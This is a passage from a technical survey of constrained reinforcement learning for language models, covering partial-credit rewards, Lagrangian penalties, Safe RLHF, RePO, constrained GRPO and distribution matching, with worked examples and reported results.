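*ScopeIF* (2026) gives partial credit without letting near misses add up to more than a success. Its reward counts the constraints met, adds the average of a 0-to-1 score for how close the failed ones came, and divides by the number of constraints. Meeting one more constraint therefore always earns more than any improvement in the failed ones. But the difference can be small. A response that meets four of five constraints and scores 0.9 for the fifth gets a reward of 0.98, against 1 for full compliance. At β = 0.1, that penalty of 0.02 reduces the odds of such a near miss by only 18%, which is too weak for a rule that allows no exceptions.

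### The power-grid study

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) used partial credit on a problem with physical constraints. Language models read a description of an electricity grid and had to return the output of each generator and the voltage at each bus (a connection point in the grid). Every generator and voltage had to stay within its limits, and the power flowing into and out of each bus had to balance. The models had no solver to do the arithmetic.

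The GRPO reward was 0.5 for a well-formed answer plus the fraction of constraints met. Before training, two models with 8 billion parameters already met the generator and voltage limits at least 98% of the time, but they rarely balanced the power. Since power balance made up about 40% of the checks, a well-formed answer could earn about 1.1 of a possible 1.5 without balancing a single bus. Training had mixed effects on the share of buses in balance:

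| Model | Grid | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, one line disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 3.1 8B | 14 buses | 3.94% | 1.37% | 0.83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 3.1 8B | 30 buses | 10.6% | 24.6% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 14 buses | 7.5% | 6.25% | 3.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 30 buses | 11.7% | 12.5% | 9.71% |

The share of all constraints met mostly stayed at 55–60%, the same plateau that Bernier and colleagues found in larger models and after supervised fine-tuning. GRPO took a model clearly past 60% only on the 30-bus grid. Even there, an average of 24.6% of buses were in balance. A fully compliant answer needs every bus in balance, so at most about a quarter of the scored answers obeyed every constraint.

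These results fit the explanation that the model gets the easy part of the reward and then stops improving. They don't prove it, because the study had no comparison run with an all-or-nothing reward. That reward would probably have been zero for almost every answer, since so few buses were in balance at the start.

### Charging only for the excess

A penalty can also start at a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* sets a limit d on the average cost and charges only for the excess, maximising

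J_R(π) − λ · max(J_C(π) − d, 0),

where J_R is the average task reward and J_C the average cost. Let P be a policy that maximises this objective, and L the best policy that respects the limit. The theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* assumes that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. It states that P earns at least as much reward as L and that, if λ ≥ R_max/ε, its average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε.

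The proof is short. Let e be P's excess over the limit. L pays no penalty, and P does at least as well as L on the penalised objective, so

J_R(P) − λe ≥ J_R(L), and therefore λe ≤ J_R(P) − J_R(L).

Since λe is never negative, P earns at least as much reward as L. The difference between two average rewards can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, this gap is R_max, and e is at most R_max/λ, as the theorem states. But if they run from −R_max to R_max, the gap is 2R_max, and the guarantee needs λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. The published proof misses this factor of 2 because it assumes, without stating it, that L's average reward is not negative.

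An example with two possible outputs shows that the correction is necessary. The safe output has reward −1 and cost 0, the unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost limit is 0. For ε = 0.8, the published theorem allows λ = 1.25. A policy that gives the unsafe output with probability q then scores 2q − 1 − 1.25q, which is highest at q = 1. The optimal policy therefore always gives the unsafe output and exceeds the limit by 1, more than the guaranteed maximum of 0.8. With the corrected value, λ = 2.5, the optimum is q = 0. Rewards of both signs are likely in practice because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero.

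The training runs also include a KL penalty, which the theorem leaves out. Repeating the argument with this penalty adds β · KL(L ‖ a) to the bound on λe. This extra term is small if some policy close to the base model stays within the limit.

### Exact penalties

In the two-output example, the excess falls to zero at a finite λ. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows more generally that penalizing the excess gives the same optimal policies as imposing the original limit once λ is above the largest Lagrange multiplier. Here, that multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit is relaxed. In the example, each extra unit of cost adds 2 units of reward, so any λ above 2 is enough.

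This is possible because the penalty has a sharp corner at the limit. A squared penalty, ρ · (excess)², is almost flat near zero, so it barely punishes small violations. In the same example, it leaves a violation rate of 1/ρ (1% at ρ = 100), which approaches zero only as ρ grows without bound. *CSPO* (2026) adds that even penalties with a corner are exact only under further regularity conditions, and that large penalties can make gradients noisier and policies too cautious.

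With a KL penalty, a finite λ can enforce a limit exactly only if the limit is above zero. For the earlier base violation rate of 10%, with β = 0.1 and no gain from violating, a limit of 1% has a multiplier of about 0.24, so any larger λ holds the optimum at exactly 1%. As the limit approaches zero, the multiplier grows without bound, which agrees with the earlier result that no finite λ removes every violation.

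### From the theorem to the trained model

The theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* covers only the average cost of an exact optimum and doesn't show that PPO finds it. The training runs used a fixed λ of 20, chosen by trial rather than calculated from R_max. If rewards spanned a range of 10, this value would guarantee only that the average excess is at most 0.5, on a cost scale from 0 to 1.

The paper defines its cost as a probability between 0 and 1, but its listed settings give limits of −0.4 and −0.5. Unless the training code rescales the cost, no policy can meet these limits, so the theorem doesn't apply. The penalty would also never switch off, which would reduce the method to the plain fixed penalty from the start of this section.

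Its experiments still show what a large fixed penalty can do. The paper trained four policies, combining the old or new cost model with either Safe RLHF's self-adjusting penalty or the fixed one. Human evaluators judged the responses to the paper's own test prompts and to JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
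|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Self-adjusting | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Self-adjusting | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6 to 11 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 to 21 with the new one. A stronger penalty helps more when the cost model penalises the right outputs. But 8.5% of the best policy's responses on JailbreakBench were still unsafe.

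With λ tuned between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. Raising λ to 30 made every plotted response score as safe on the paper's cost model, but many lost much of their helpfulness score.

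## Setting a limit on violations and adjusting the penalty

To choose a fixed penalty, the developer has to guess how much reward violations bring. In constrained optimisation, the developer instead sets a limit on violations, and an algorithm raises or lowers the penalty during training until the model meets that limit.

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards on the way. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit d on its expected total. With one cost and the usual KL penalty, the problem is to

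maximise J_R(π) − β · KL(π ‖ a) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R and J_C are again the average reward and average cost. If each violation costs 1, J_C is the violation rate.

### Two alternating updates

The usual method moves the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − β · KL(π ‖ a) − λ · (J_C(π) − d).

Training then alternates between two updates, with step sizes η and α:

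1. Change the policy's parameters θ to raise L: θ ← θ + η · (gradient of L with respect to θ).
2. Change the multiplier to lower L: λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_C − d)).

The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The multiplier can settle only where the average cost equals the limit, or at zero if the model meets the limit without any penalty.

The earlier case can illustrate the updates. Its base model breaks the rule in 10% of outputs, β is 0.1, and each violation earns 0.8 of extra task reward. This example sets the limit at 1% and α at 0.5. It also assumes that the policy reaches its optimum for the current λ before each multiplier update, so the formula for the optimal policy gives the violation rate. At λ = 0 the rate is 99.7%, and the first update gives λ = 0 + 0.5 × (0.997 − 0.01) = 0.49.

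| Multiplier updates so far | λ | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 70.4% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 4.3% |
| 12 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| Final value | 1.04 | 1.0% |

λ ends at 1.04, the penalty that the earlier formula prescribes, without anyone having to know the gain of 0.8 in advance. It changes slowly near the end because each update is proportional to the remaining excess. Lowering λ after it has risen too high takes even longer, since a model that always breaks the rule raises it by 0.495 per update, while one that never breaks the rule lowers it by only 0.005. With a strict limit, a multiplier that overshoots can therefore keep a model overcautious for a long time.

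### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* brought this method to chat models. Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained the cost model. Separating the two questions made annotators more consistent, raising their agreement from 62% on a single overall preference to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety.

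The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (J_C − d).

J_C is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. In the third round of training, α was 0.04, λ started at 1 and the limit was −3. If the average cost had been 0, which is 3 above the limit, the first update would have raised ln λ by 0.12 and λ to 1.13. A second update at the same average cost would have raised λ to 1.29. The policy update divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so a growing penalty changes the balance between reward and cost without making the steps ever larger.

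The researchers applied the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. In each round, they collected new answers and human labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, they also wrote prompts designed to draw harmful answers from the latest model. On the project's own evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful.

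That fall is the combined effect of new prompts, new labels, new cost models and the adjustable penalty. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the effect of adjusting the penalty. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either safety or helpfulness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced them better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred the model with the adjustable penalty. This result concerns the balance between the two objectives, and a large fixed penalty can still produce safer answers, as the experiments in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* showed.

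No method has clearly superseded Safe RLHF, but later ones have improved on parts of it. One adds a statistical test of the trained model's average cost. Several others need less memory than Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) presents a version that trains two models instead of three and compares it with six others. The new method scored best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, but Safe RLHF's final model beat it on Safe RLHF's own test prompts. All the scores came from reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF, which may have favoured Safe RLHF's model.

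### Penalising each answer's excess

Suppose half of the prompts get answers with a cost of −2 and the other half get answers with a cost of 1.9. The average cost is −0.05, which meets a limit of 0, so the multiplier falls even though half of the answers are unsafe.

To prevent this "safety compensation", Peng and colleagues developed Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which counts only the part of each answer's cost above zero. The answers with a cost of −2 then count as 0, and the average rises to 0.95. The multiplier update becomes

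λ ← min(λ_max, λ + α · average of max(C, 0)),

so the penalty grows as long as any sampled answer is unsafe, and it never falls. This λ is not an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The theory of such multipliers usually relies on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet the limit with room to spare. An average excess can't be less than zero, so no policy has room to spare.

Peng and colleagues prove that penalising the excess in this way is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe if λ can grow without bound. In practice, they cap λ to keep training under control. Once λ reaches the cap, the method penalises each answer's excess at a fixed rate, so the optimum still includes some violations.

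Each policy update uses the sign of the cost to separate the sampled answers into safe and unsafe. It scores safe answers only on helpfulness. For unsafe answers, it gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so at λ = 9, 90% of the weight is on reducing harm.

The experiments used two base models. The cost model that RePO had used in training judged safety on Safe RLHF's test prompts, and GPT-4 judged it mostly on prompts from other safety datasets.

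| Base model | Training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Alpaca-7B, average costs were similar after Safe RLHF (−12.50) and RePO (−13.85), but 9.4% of answers were unsafe after Safe RLHF, compared with 3.9% after RePO. The reward model also rated RePO's answers as more helpful. The Llama results are a fairer test of the algorithm, because Peng and colleagues trained both Llama models themselves but used a released model for Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B. RePO was still far from guaranteeing that every answer would be safe, as GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of the answers from each RePO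 model to be unsafe.

### From the average policy to the final one

Theorems about alternating updates often describe the average of all the policies produced during training, but developers normally release the last one. For example, Du and colleagues' algorithm keeps the policy from each of K rounds and returns one of them at random. Its excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, apart from errors in estimating rewards and costs. If half of the saved policies have a violation rate of 2% and the other half never break the rule, the average rate is 1%, but the last policy's rate could be 2%.

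Violation rates can swing in this way because the multiplier reacts late. It keeps rising as long as the rate is above the limit, so it peaks when the model first meets the limit. The high penalty then pushes the rate below the limit, the multiplier falls, and violations return.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the problem with a much simpler objective. In its one-dimensional form, x moves to raise the product xy and y moves to lower it, so the balance point is x = y = 0. The updates are

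x ← x + α · y and y ← y − α · x.

Adding the squares of the new values gives (1 + α²)(x² + y²), so every step ends farther from the balance point than it began. With α = 0.1, the pair is 64% farther away after 100 steps than at the start. Because the path circles the balance point, the average of the points visited is only about a quarter as far from it as the starting point, so a good average doesn't imply a good final point.

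Optimistic updates correct for this delay by predicting the next gradient. A simple version replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which is what the next gradient would be if the latest change repeated. If the violation rate was 5 percentage points above the limit in the last round and is 3 points above it now, the multiplier update uses 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 point. The multiplier's growth therefore slows before the violation rate falls to the limit. In the xy example, 100 optimistic steps with α = 0.1 end about 39% closer to the balance point than they started.

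The full method of Li and colleagues uses predictions in both the policy and the multiplier updates. They tested it on a problem with two possible answers. One answer earns a reward of 1, but its probability must not exceed 30%. Even with a small KL penalty, the ordinary updates kept oscillating, while the optimistic ones converged.

They also prove that the final policy and multiplier converge to the optimum at a geometric rate, meaning that a bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The theorem assumes exact updates, bounded rewards, a base model that gives every answer some probability, and at least one policy that meets the limits with room to spare. For a neural network with inexact updates, the final policy reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in the updates. The room-to-spare assumption allows a limit such as 1%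 on the violation rate but excludes a limit of zero, since no policy can have a negative rate.

Li and colleagues tested the optimistic version on a real language model by training Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, applying the prediction only to the multiplier's gradient. The optimistic version had better final average scores for both helpfulness and safety than the ordinary method. But the researchers had deliberately chosen large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic version tolerates poor settings better, but not that it beats a well-tuned ordinary method.

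### Constraints in GRPO

Adjusting a penalty inside GRPO creates a further problem, because GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of combining the task reward R and the cost C into one score, R − λC, before normalising.

Suppose the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and violations occur independently of it in 1% of outputs. The variance of the cost is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the standard deviation of the combined score is

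σ = √(0.25 + 0.0099 · λ²).

Dividing by σ gives the task reward a weight of 1/σ and a violation a weight of λ/σ:

| λ | Weight on the task reward | Weight on a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 9.7 |

Raising λ from 0 to 10 cuts the weight on the task from 2.0 to about 0.9, although the task reward has not changed. Doubling λ to 20 increases the weight on a violation by only about 9% and nearly halves the weight on the task. With two constraints, a higher multiplier for one would also reduce the weight on the other.

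These weights hold for a very large group. About 92% of groups of eight contain no violation, and in those the weight on the task stays at about 2.0. In a group with one violation, the cost has a standard deviation of 0.33, and at λ = 10 the weight on the task drops to about 0.3.

Constrained GRPO normalises each signal separately and then combines the results:

A = λ_R · (normalised reward) − λ_1 · (normalised cost 1) − λ_2 · (normalised cost 2) − …

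The weights, including λ_R for the task, always add up to one. Raising one constraint's weight still lowers the others, but only because the sum is fixed, and no longer through the spread of the combined score. However, because each cost is divided by its own standard deviation, λ is no longer the amount of reward deducted per unit of violation. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective, so that objective's guarantees don't automatically apply.

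Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Each kind of violation had a limit of 1%. Normalising first made training more stable across five runs and let the violation rates rise towards their limits, which gave the agent more freedom to reach the goal. Combining first kept both rates close to zero. The researchers count this as a fault because the agent did not use its allowance, but a rate near zero would be the better result for a rule that permits no violations.

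The main experiment fine-tuned a vision–language model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path over the next four seconds. The constraints were no at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the correct direction, each with a limit of 1% on violations. The main reward combined progress, comfort and similar goals. The violation rates on 450 difficult real scenes were:

| Training | Collisions | Off the drivable area | Wrong direction |
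|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 21.1% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, no reward if any rule is broken | 10.3% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 4.5% | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 4.3% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| PPO with Lagrange multipliers | 1.4% | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Normalising first was better than combining first on all three rules, but it met none of the 1% limits on these scenes. On synthetic scenes that started the car in a wrong position or direction, its violation rates were 14.7%, 17.0% and 10.3%. PPO had fewer collisions and direction errors in both tests. The all-or-nothing reward, which had worked best for instruction following in *AdvancedIF*, more than doubled the collision rate here, though the car made more progress along its route.

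An experiment on school mathematics problems also showed a gap between training and test results. Girgis and colleagues trained models to write short solutions while meeting minimums for the share of correct answers and for two properties of the format. They set the correctness targets at 75%, 90% and 95% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three models met their targets on the training problems. On the test problems they reached 71%, 80% and 89%, compared with 64%, 75% and 73% when training combined the signals first. Training adjusts a multiplier using only the outputs produced during training, so the multiplier can't correct a shortfall on new problems.

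A limit the model cannot meet can also stop progress on the other constraints. Its multiplier keeps rising, and because the weights add up to one, that constraint can eventually take almost all the weight. For this reason Girgis and colleagues gave the smaller models lower targets for correctness.

### When a combined score works against a constraint

Even with separate normalisation, improving the combined score can make one of its parts worse. Lu and Jiang (2026) derive a condition for this in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. After a small policy update that raises the combined score, an objective improves if its reward covaries positively with that score and worsens if it covaries negatively.

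Applied to the score R − λC, the condition means that violations become rarer when

λ > Cov(R, C) / Var(C).

For a yes-or-no rule and a single prompt, the ratio on the right is the average task reward of outputs that break the rule minus that of outputs that obey it. This is the gain G from the earlier formula, measured on the current policy. Until λ exceeds G, each small step makes violations more common, even while λ is rising.

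Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives, including Lagrange multipliers, when training models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Lagrangian method and most of the others made answers shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from its peak. On Qwen3-1.7B, the same Lagrangian method improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity. How well an adjustable penalty works therefore depends on the base model as well as the update rule.

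### Molecules with an energy limit

The same approach can train generators that do not write text token by token. A flow model turns random noise step by step into a finished output, such as the three-dimensional structure of a molecule. In *Constrained Flow Optimization via Sequential Fine-Tuning for Molecular Design*, Gutjahr, De Santi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such a model to produce molecules with a large dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly electric charge is distributed. They constrained the average energy to at most −80 hartree, using energy as a rough indicator of chemical stability.

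Their algorithm, Constrained Flow Optimization (CFO), runs a series of ordinary fine-tuning problems. In each one, a molecule x with reward r(x) and cost c(x) receives the score

f(x) = r(x) − (ρ/2) · max(0, c(x) − B + λ/ρ)²,

where B is the limit and ρ sets the strength of the squared penalty. (The paper gives λ the opposite sign.) To make up for the flatness of a squared penalty near the limit, the term λ/ρ makes the penalty start below the limit, so that its slope there is λ. After each round, the algorithm measures how far the average cost is above or below B, multiplies that gap by ρ and adds the result to λ, which has to stay between zero and a set maximum. If the model isn't approaching the limit fast enough, the algorithm also increases ρ.

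Over six rounds of ten gradient steps, CFO raised the average dipole moment from 6.55 to 8.39 debye and brought the average energy to −82.28 hartree, within the limit. Fine-tuning for the reward alone gave almost the same dipole moment, 8.37 debye, but an average energy of −78.31 hartree. Gutjahr and colleagues tried 18 fixed penalty weights between one millionth and one million. Only two matched CFO's reward while keeping the energy within the limit, and the search took about 727 minutes, compared with 44 for CFO.

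Although CFO's molecules met the energy limit on average, only 61.4% met it individually, compared with 40.6% after training for the reward alone. The share of chemically valid molecules fell from 34% before fine-tuning to 9%, because the constraint did not require validity. Training for the reward alone reduced the share to 4%.

The convergence theorem allows either result because it doesn't cover individual molecules or a run that stops after six rounds. It guarantees that if some policy can meet the average limit and the error in each fine-tuning round stays bounded, any policy to which the sequence converges also meets that limit. Reaching the highest possible reward also requires the fine-tuning errors to shrink to zero, which Gutjahr and colleagues say is rarely achievable in practice. In another experiment, they replaced the energy limit with a learned test of validity, and the predicted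 violation rate fell from 53% to 39%.

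## Training towards the permitted outputs of the original model

Penalties and limits act on the score of each output, and those scores determine the trained model's distribution. In distribution matching, the developer first chooses a target distribution, then trains the policy to match it as closely as possible. For a hard constraint, the natural choice is the filtered distribution g.

### The distributional policy gradient

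Khalifa and colleagues measure the distance to the target with KL(g ‖ π), the average of log(g(y)/π(y)) over outputs drawn from g:

KL(g ‖ π) = Σ g(y) · log g(y) − Σ g(y) · log π(y).

Only the second sum depends on the policy, so training should move the parameters along

Σ g(y) · ∇log π(y),

where ∇log π(y) is the gradient of the log-probability of y. With samples from g, this would be ordinary supervised training on permitted outputs. But such samples are expensive when the base model rarely obeys the rule. The method therefore samples from another distribution q, the proposal, and corrects for the difference. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) gives

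Σ g(y) · ∇log π(y) = (1/Z) · E_q[ (P(y)/q(y)) · ∇log π(y) ], with P(y) = a(y) · b(y).

The ratio P(y)/q(y) is the importance weight. It is easy to compute, because the base model supplies a(y) and the checker supplies b(y). The constant Z affects only the step size. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw an output y from q, which starts as the base model.
2. Compute P(y)/q(y), which is zero if the checker rejects y.
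3. Change the parameters by the step size times P(y)/q(y) times ∇log π(y).
4. Every so often, estimate whether the policy is closer to g than q is. If so, replace q with a copy of the policy.

Updating q matters most when few outputs satisfy the constraint. If one output in 10,000 complies, almost every sample from the base model has a weight of zero, whereas a partly trained policy produces useful samples far more often. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with three words of different rarity. Training converged much faster when q was updated than when it was kept fixed, and the advantage was larger for rarer words.

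### The difference from REINFORCE

REINFORCE with reward b rewards all permitted outputs equally. Suppose the base model writes A in 6% of cases, B in 3% and forbidden outputs in the other 91%, so g assigns probability 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B. Partway through training, the policy writes A in 80% of cases, B in 10% and forbidden outputs in 10%. In a simplified policy with one parameter per output, the average push on an output is again its probability times its advantage. For REINFORCE, the advantage is b(y) minus the compliance rate of 0.9. For matching with q = π, the advantage is g(y)/π(y) − 1, so the push is g(y) − π(y).

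| Output | Target g | Current policy | Push from REINFORCE | Push from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.7% | 80% | +0.08 | −0.13 |
| B | 33.3% | 10% | +0.01 | +0.23 |
| Forbidden | 0% | 10% | −0.09 | −0.10 |

Both methods make forbidden outputs rarer, but REINFORCE favours A, which the policy already overproduces, while matching restores B. Once every output complies, any mixture of A and B receives the full reward, so the reward does not push the policy back towards B.

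The "−1" in the matching advantage is a baseline that Korbak and colleagues added in 2022. Without it, a forbidden output has no effect on the update. In their experiments with batches of 256 passages, the method with the baseline needed about a million samples before half of its passages contained "amazing", and the original method never reached half.

Korbak and colleagues stress that training does not maximise the average of P(y)/π(y), although this ratio takes the place of a reward in the formula. The average is the sum of π(y) · P(y)/π(y), which equals Z for any policy that can produce every permitted output, so no such policy has a higher average than another.

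### The GPT-2 experiments

Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) with 17 constraints on single outputs. Nine required a particular word. The most common of these words, "US", appeared in about 0.7% of the base model's passages, and the rarest, "amusing", in about 0.006%. Four constraints required at least one word from a list about a topic such as politics, and four required a learned classifier to assign a label such as "very positive" or "clickbait".

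They compared matching with three kinds of reward training. REINFORCE reached high compliance very early, but its text degenerated. Under the "very positive" constraint, one passage began "High quality performance high quality performance product". A second version of REINFORCE used P(y) as the reward, which favours permitted outputs that are likely under the base model. All 10,000 of its samples were the same fluent sentence, because a policy maximises the average of P(y) by always producing the most probable permitted output.

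The strongest baseline was PPO with a KL penalty, the method of Ziegler and colleagues. Under the same constraint, it produced one sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples and another 3,560 times. It often lost variety in this way in 5 of the 17 experiments. The exact optimum of the penalised objective keeps the relative probabilities of permitted outputs, so the loss of variety comes from how training approaches that optimum.

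Matching gave the most varied text and came closest to g, but its average compliance was slightly below PPO's. Matching's compliance was still below 100% when training stopped, though it was rising. Korbak and colleagues found the same pattern in six similar tasks.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies, then required every biography it generated to be about someone in a given profession and half of them to be about women. They used word lists to identify professions and pronouns to identify women.

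| Required profession | Share before | Share after (target 100%) | Women before | Women after (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.1% | 82.4% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

Even the best model broke the profession rule in about 7% of its biographies, and the model for science broke it in about 25%. The rarer the profession was in the base model's output, the more often the trained model broke the rule.

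### Training on compliant text alone

Noisy importance weights could explain part of this shortfall. To test whether a model could do better without them, Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million passages from GPT-2 and kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing", which are samples from the filtered distribution itself. They set aside 500 for validation and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest with ordinary supervised learning.

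The validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts compliant passages it has not seen, was lowest when only about 56% of newly generated passages contained the word. Further training raised compliance but also raised the validation loss, a sign that the model was memorising its training passages. Training on perfect samples of the target therefore did not achieve full compliance without overfitting. The experiment covered one word, one small model and about 4,100 training passages, so more data or a larger model might raise the 56%. GUARD, Kim and colleagues' method, adds rejection sampling to this kind of training.

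### Two directions of the KL divergence

Korbak and colleagues prove that KL-penalised reinforcement learning is also a form of distribution matching. Its target π* approaches g as β falls towards zero, but the method minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π*).

The forward divergence, KL(g ‖ π), averages over the target's outputs. If v is the policy's violation rate and π⁺ is its distribution over permitted outputs alone, then

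KL(g ‖ π) = KL(g ‖ π⁺) − log(1 − v).

A violation rate of 10% adds only about 0.11 to this divergence, and a rate of 1% adds about 0.01, but giving any permitted output zero probability makes it infinite. A policy that cannot match g exactly may therefore reduce the divergence more by covering additional permitted outputs than by removing its last violations.

The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ g), averages over the policy's own outputs. It is infinite if the policy can break the rule, but it only lightly penalises a policy for leaving out permitted outputs. A policy that always complies and keeps only a tenth of g, in the original proportions, has a reverse divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. The penalised objective multiplies this divergence by β. At β = 0.01, dropping 90% of the permitted distribution lowers the objective by 0.023, which equals the reward lost by breaking the rule in 2.3%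 of outputs.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that the choice of divergence, and not the filtered target, causes the loss of variety. Their method, α-DPG, moves between the two directions by replacing the matching weight g(y)/π(y) with

(g(y)/π(y))^(1−α).

At α = 0, this is the distributional policy gradient. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes nearly the same for every permitted output, as in REINFORCE. In the example with A and B, B gets four times the weight of A at α = 0, 2.8 times at α = 0.25, and 1.001 times at α = 0.999.

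The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof, and let it try each of 200 test problems 256 times. Models trained with α near 1 matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the success rate of single attempts. At α = 0.25, single attempts succeeded less often, but the model solved more problems at least once than any other model in the comparison. With one attempt per problem, GRPO without a KL penalty did much better than the base model, but with 16 attempts the base model had overtaken it. On one problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

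A failed proof attempt does little harm because Lean rejects it, but the same is not true of a released output that breaks a hard constraint. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that the gain in variety comes with "less strict adherence to the verifier's feedback", which could be more concerning when the verifier enforces a policy on behaviour. They also had to cap the weights to keep training stable at low α, and they tested only one task and one base model.

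### Sampling noise

The direction of the divergence may be only part of the explanation. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the ideal update for a yes-or-no reward in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. This update gets the most reward for a given penalty on moving away from the current policy, and it multiplies the probabilities of all permitted outputs by the same factor. In the earlier example, it would keep A eight times as likely as B, whereas the REINFORCE step increases the ratio.

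Real updates also rely on a limited number of samples, and the sampling errors build up. If a policy produces ten permitted outputs with equal probability and is refitted exactly to ten samples, on average only about 6.5 of the outputs appear in the sample, and the others can never return. Repeating this eventually leaves one output, although no round favours any of them on average. Actual training takes much smaller steps, but Huang and colleagues prove, under a condition on the shape of the policy's entropy (a measure of variety), that such noise lowers the entropy on average, though a single step can still raise it.

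The usual KL penalty counteracts this drift. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that output diversity keeps declining without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on the training problems. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty on the distribution of successful outputs, to restrict gains in reward less than the usual penalty does. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead approximates the forward divergence within each group of sampled outputs, which avoids sampling from the target.

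### Constraints on proportions

No single biography can satisfy or break a rule such as "half of all biographies should be about women". Rewarding every biography about a woman would push the share about women towards 100%, which is as far from the target as 0%.

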